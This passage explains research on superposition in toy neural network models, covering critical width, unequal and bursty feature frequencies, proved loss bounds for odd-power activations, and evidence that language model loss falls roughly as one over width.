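Guo and colleagues trained models with up to 65,536 features, all equally important and equally frequent in the main experiments. Below the critical width, the features still split into two groups, one with direction lengths of order 1 and the other with lengths of almost zero. They call this partial representation. As they added dimensions, the second group shrank, and above the critical width all features had nearly the same length and bias.

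They counted represented features with the ratio (Σ||W_i||²)² / Σ||W_i||⁴, which equals r if r directions have the same length and the rest are zero. The count was above m at every width, so even partial representation involves superposition. As width increased, the count rose continuously to n, without the jump that occurs when two features compete for one dimension. Under the simple formula, the number of features per dimension should be constant until all features are represented, but in trained models it peaked near the transition. Guo and colleagues note that the formula requires log(n/E) to be much larger than 1, which no feasible experiment achieves.

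The split into two groups conflicts with Cowsik and colleagues' assumption that the model treats all features alike. Their construction represents every feature at every width. In the narrowest models this makes little difference to the loss, because a feature buried in noise is reconstructed hardly better than a dropped one. That may be why the loss curves agreed so well. Guo and colleagues likewise found that forcing all directions to have equal length removed the transition but left the shape of the loss curve much the same.

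The loss follows different laws on the two sides. In models far below the critical width, dropped features dominate, so the loss is about E/(3n) per feature and barely depends on m. Far above it, but with m still much smaller than n, the loss is about

(E²/6nm) log(n/E)

and falls as 1/m. Going from 50 to 100 active features doubles the first expression and multiplies the second by about 3.5. Cowsik and colleagues had already derived the same two regimes, with a loss of order p in very narrow models and of order p²n/m, up to logarithms, in wider ones.

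Training also gives more consistent results at this scale than in the small models, which often settled into different arrangements depending on the starting point. Guo and colleagues repeated several of their settings with ten random seeds each, and the differences in loss and in the share of represented features were too small to see in their plots.

### Unequal and bursty features

Real features differ in frequency. Guo and colleagues modelled this by making p_i proportional to i^(−ε), so that ε = 0 gives equal frequencies and larger values make them more uneven. As ε increased, the critical width rose and the loss fell.

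The critical width rises because the rarest features are the last to be worth storing. When a feature becomes rarer, the gain from representing it and the noise it causes in other outputs both shrink in proportion to p_i. But its own output is inactive more of the time, so it needs a stronger negative bias, which distorts its signal more. Representing a rare feature therefore adds more loss relative to the gain.

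The loss falls for two reasons. Below the critical width, the dropped features are the rare ones, which matter least. Above it, frequent features receive less noise because they get the larger share of the dimensions described earlier. The simple theory leaves out this second effect because it gives every represented feature the same share. Guo and colleagues therefore added a correction for small differences in frequency. It predicted the right direction of each change in the trained models but overestimated its size. The differences were not small in the setting they tested, ε = 0.2, where the most frequent feature was already about five times as frequent as the average.

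The transition is clear only up to an ε of about 1. At ε = 2, direction length varied smoothly with frequency, and no gap separated represented features from dropped ones.

Guo and colleagues also made the number of active features vary more between inputs than it would if features were independent. With an average of 20 active features, independence gives a variance of about 20, and they raised the variance to as much as 200. This increased both the loss above the critical width and the critical width itself. The bias is fixed, so it can't adjust to inputs with far more active features than usual, where the noise is strongest. Below the critical width the loss hardly changed, because the error from a dropped feature depends only on how often that feature is active.

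### Bounds for odd powers

The results above rely on a Gaussian approximation. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner instead prove bounds that hold for every W, in the variant of the model that replaces the ReLU with an odd power u, such as the cube discussed earlier. The output for feature i is then entry i of W^T W x raised to the power u.

Let G be the largest amount by which any W can lower the loss, compared with storing nothing. Without overlap, G is of order pm. With overlapping directions, up to constant factors,

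min(pm^u, m p^(1/u)) ≤ G ≤ min(pm^u, m)

The constants depend on u and the distribution of the active values. Features must be independent, equally frequent and equally important, with active values that are symmetric around zero. The model has no bias, its number of dimensions must be large, and n must exceed m^u. The ceiling of order m needs a further condition on the active values, which a normal distribution satisfies.

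The ceiling pm^u comes from reducing the problem to the linear case. The u-th power of the inner product of two vectors with m entries is an inner product of two vectors with m^u entries. The network's output is therefore a linear function of m^u numbers computed from the input, and each of these can reduce the loss by at most order p. The other ceiling comes from the bottleneck, because m numbers can carry only limited information about the input, whatever the decoder. This part of the argument doesn't depend on the activation function.

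For the lower bound, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner construct m^u directions whose overlaps are all at most of order 1/√m. Raising a leak of this size to the power u shrinks it to order m^(−u/2), and its square is of order m^(−u). One active feature leaks into m^u outputs, so the squared leaks add up to an error of order 1. This error is comparable to the feature's own signal, and rescaling all the directions by the right factor leaves a net gain.

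As with the cube, the two bounds agree when p is below m^(−u) and leave a gap for denser inputs, but overlap still has a large advantage there. For the cube with m = 100 and p = 0.01, ignoring constants, features at right angles remove a loss of order 1, while overlapping features remove between 22 and 100. The construction that gives the lower figure stores about 2,150 features, of which 22 are active at a time.

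So the benefit of overlap can outweigh the interference even when many stored features are active together, and this result no longer depends on a Gaussian approximation. The activation function still matters, because an odd power shrinks small leaks of either sign, whereas the ReLU needs a negative bias to deal with positive ones. The construction uses deep results on finite fields, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner think gradient descent is unlikely to find anything so structured. Their simulations with 10 and 15 dimensions agreed with the proved rate for very sparse inputs and were inconclusive for denser ones.

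### Width and loss in toy models

Larger language models have lower losses, and the improvement closely follows a power law. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes that interference is one cause, because noise from overlapping directions falls as 1/m.

They tested the idea in toy models with up to 10,240 features of unequal frequency, using weight decay to control the amount of superposition. Positive weight decay shrinks the directions and leads to what they call weak superposition, in which the model stores roughly the m most frequent features and drops the others. With negative weight decay, training pushes all directions towards length one, which leads to strong superposition, where the model represents every feature.

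Under weak superposition, the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features, so how it falls with the width m depends only on the feature frequencies. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the loss falls as m^(−(α−1)). If the frequencies don't follow a power law, the loss doesn't either.

Under strong superposition, the loss fell approximately as 1/m for very different kinds of data. The fitted exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05 for exponentially decreasing frequencies, 1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law with α = 1.2, and 0.89 ± 0.05 for linearly decreasing frequencies. Liu and colleagues found an exception when α was above about 1.5, where the exponent was close to 2(α − 1). They attribute this to the rarest features being crowded together, because only about m²/2 directions can all have small overlaps with one another. But if the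 loss were simply the sum of a part that falls as 1/m and a part that falls faster, the 1/m part should dominate in wide models. They acknowledge that their rule for the exponent is an observation they can't derive.

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports that loss falls as width increases, with an exponent of 1.30 ± 0.01, in a related toy model with 32 to 512 dimensions. Doubling the width there divides the loss by about 2.5 instead of 2.

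Liu and colleagues also found that the loss is roughly proportional to E, while the later theory of Guo and colleagues predicts that it grows almost as E². The two results probably apply to different ranges of E. Liu and colleagues used averages between 1 and about 7.5 active features, with a few features active far more often than the rest, whereas the quadratic law requires E to be much larger than 1.

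### Evidence from language models

To compare the toy model with real networks, Liu and colleagues examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in a model's vocabulary (a word or part of a word) as a feature. The feature's direction is that token's row in the output head, the matrix that turns the last hidden vector into a score for every token.

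No token had a direction of zero length, so Liu and colleagues place these models in the strong regime. The average squared overlap between normalized directions fell roughly as 1/m. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent close to 1, within the range where the toy model's loss also falls as 1/m.

They then measured the models' losses on four text datasets and fitted them with

loss = C/m^α_m + constant

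The constant covers the loss that doesn't depend on width, such as the loss that remains because text is never fully predictable. Each combination of model family and dataset had its own constant, but all 16 shared C and the exponent α_m, which the fit put at 0.91 ± 0.04. Liu and colleagues inferred a similar exponent, 0.88 ± 0.06, from published results on Chinchilla, a series of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling.

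These exponents are close to the predicted value of 1, though the first is slightly more than two standard errors below it. Language models minimize a different loss, cross-entropy, which penalizes a low probability for the correct next token. Liu and colleagues argue that this loss also depends on the squares of small overlaps, which would preserve the 1/m law, but their argument is approximate.

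The overlap measurement can't show that training arranged the tokens' directions to reduce interference. Randomly chosen directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m, so an untrained output head would give the same result. The measurement does confirm that there are many more tokens than dimensions and that their directions are spread fairly evenly. But tokens don't cover the concepts that a language model represents in its middle layers, and some of the overlap between related tokens may be useful, as it was for related words in the models of Prieto and colleagues.

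The loss measurement has a different weakness. Wider models in these families usually also have more layers, which reduce the loss too. Liu and colleagues don't measure the two effects separately. They assume that errors from width and depth are similar in size and fall at similar rates, in which case the combined loss would still show an exponent near 1. Shi and colleagues conclude in their survey that the results support one interpretation of the output head but don't identify what makes the whole network's loss fall. A more direct test would change only the width or only the feature statistics and check whether interference predicts the change in loss.

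Guo and colleagues cite one experiment that comes closer to this. Sarkar and Deka trained narrow networks to imitate a language model and found that the loss would not fall below a floor when the width was too small. They attribute the floor to dropped features, and in their account the critical width again grows as E log(n/E).
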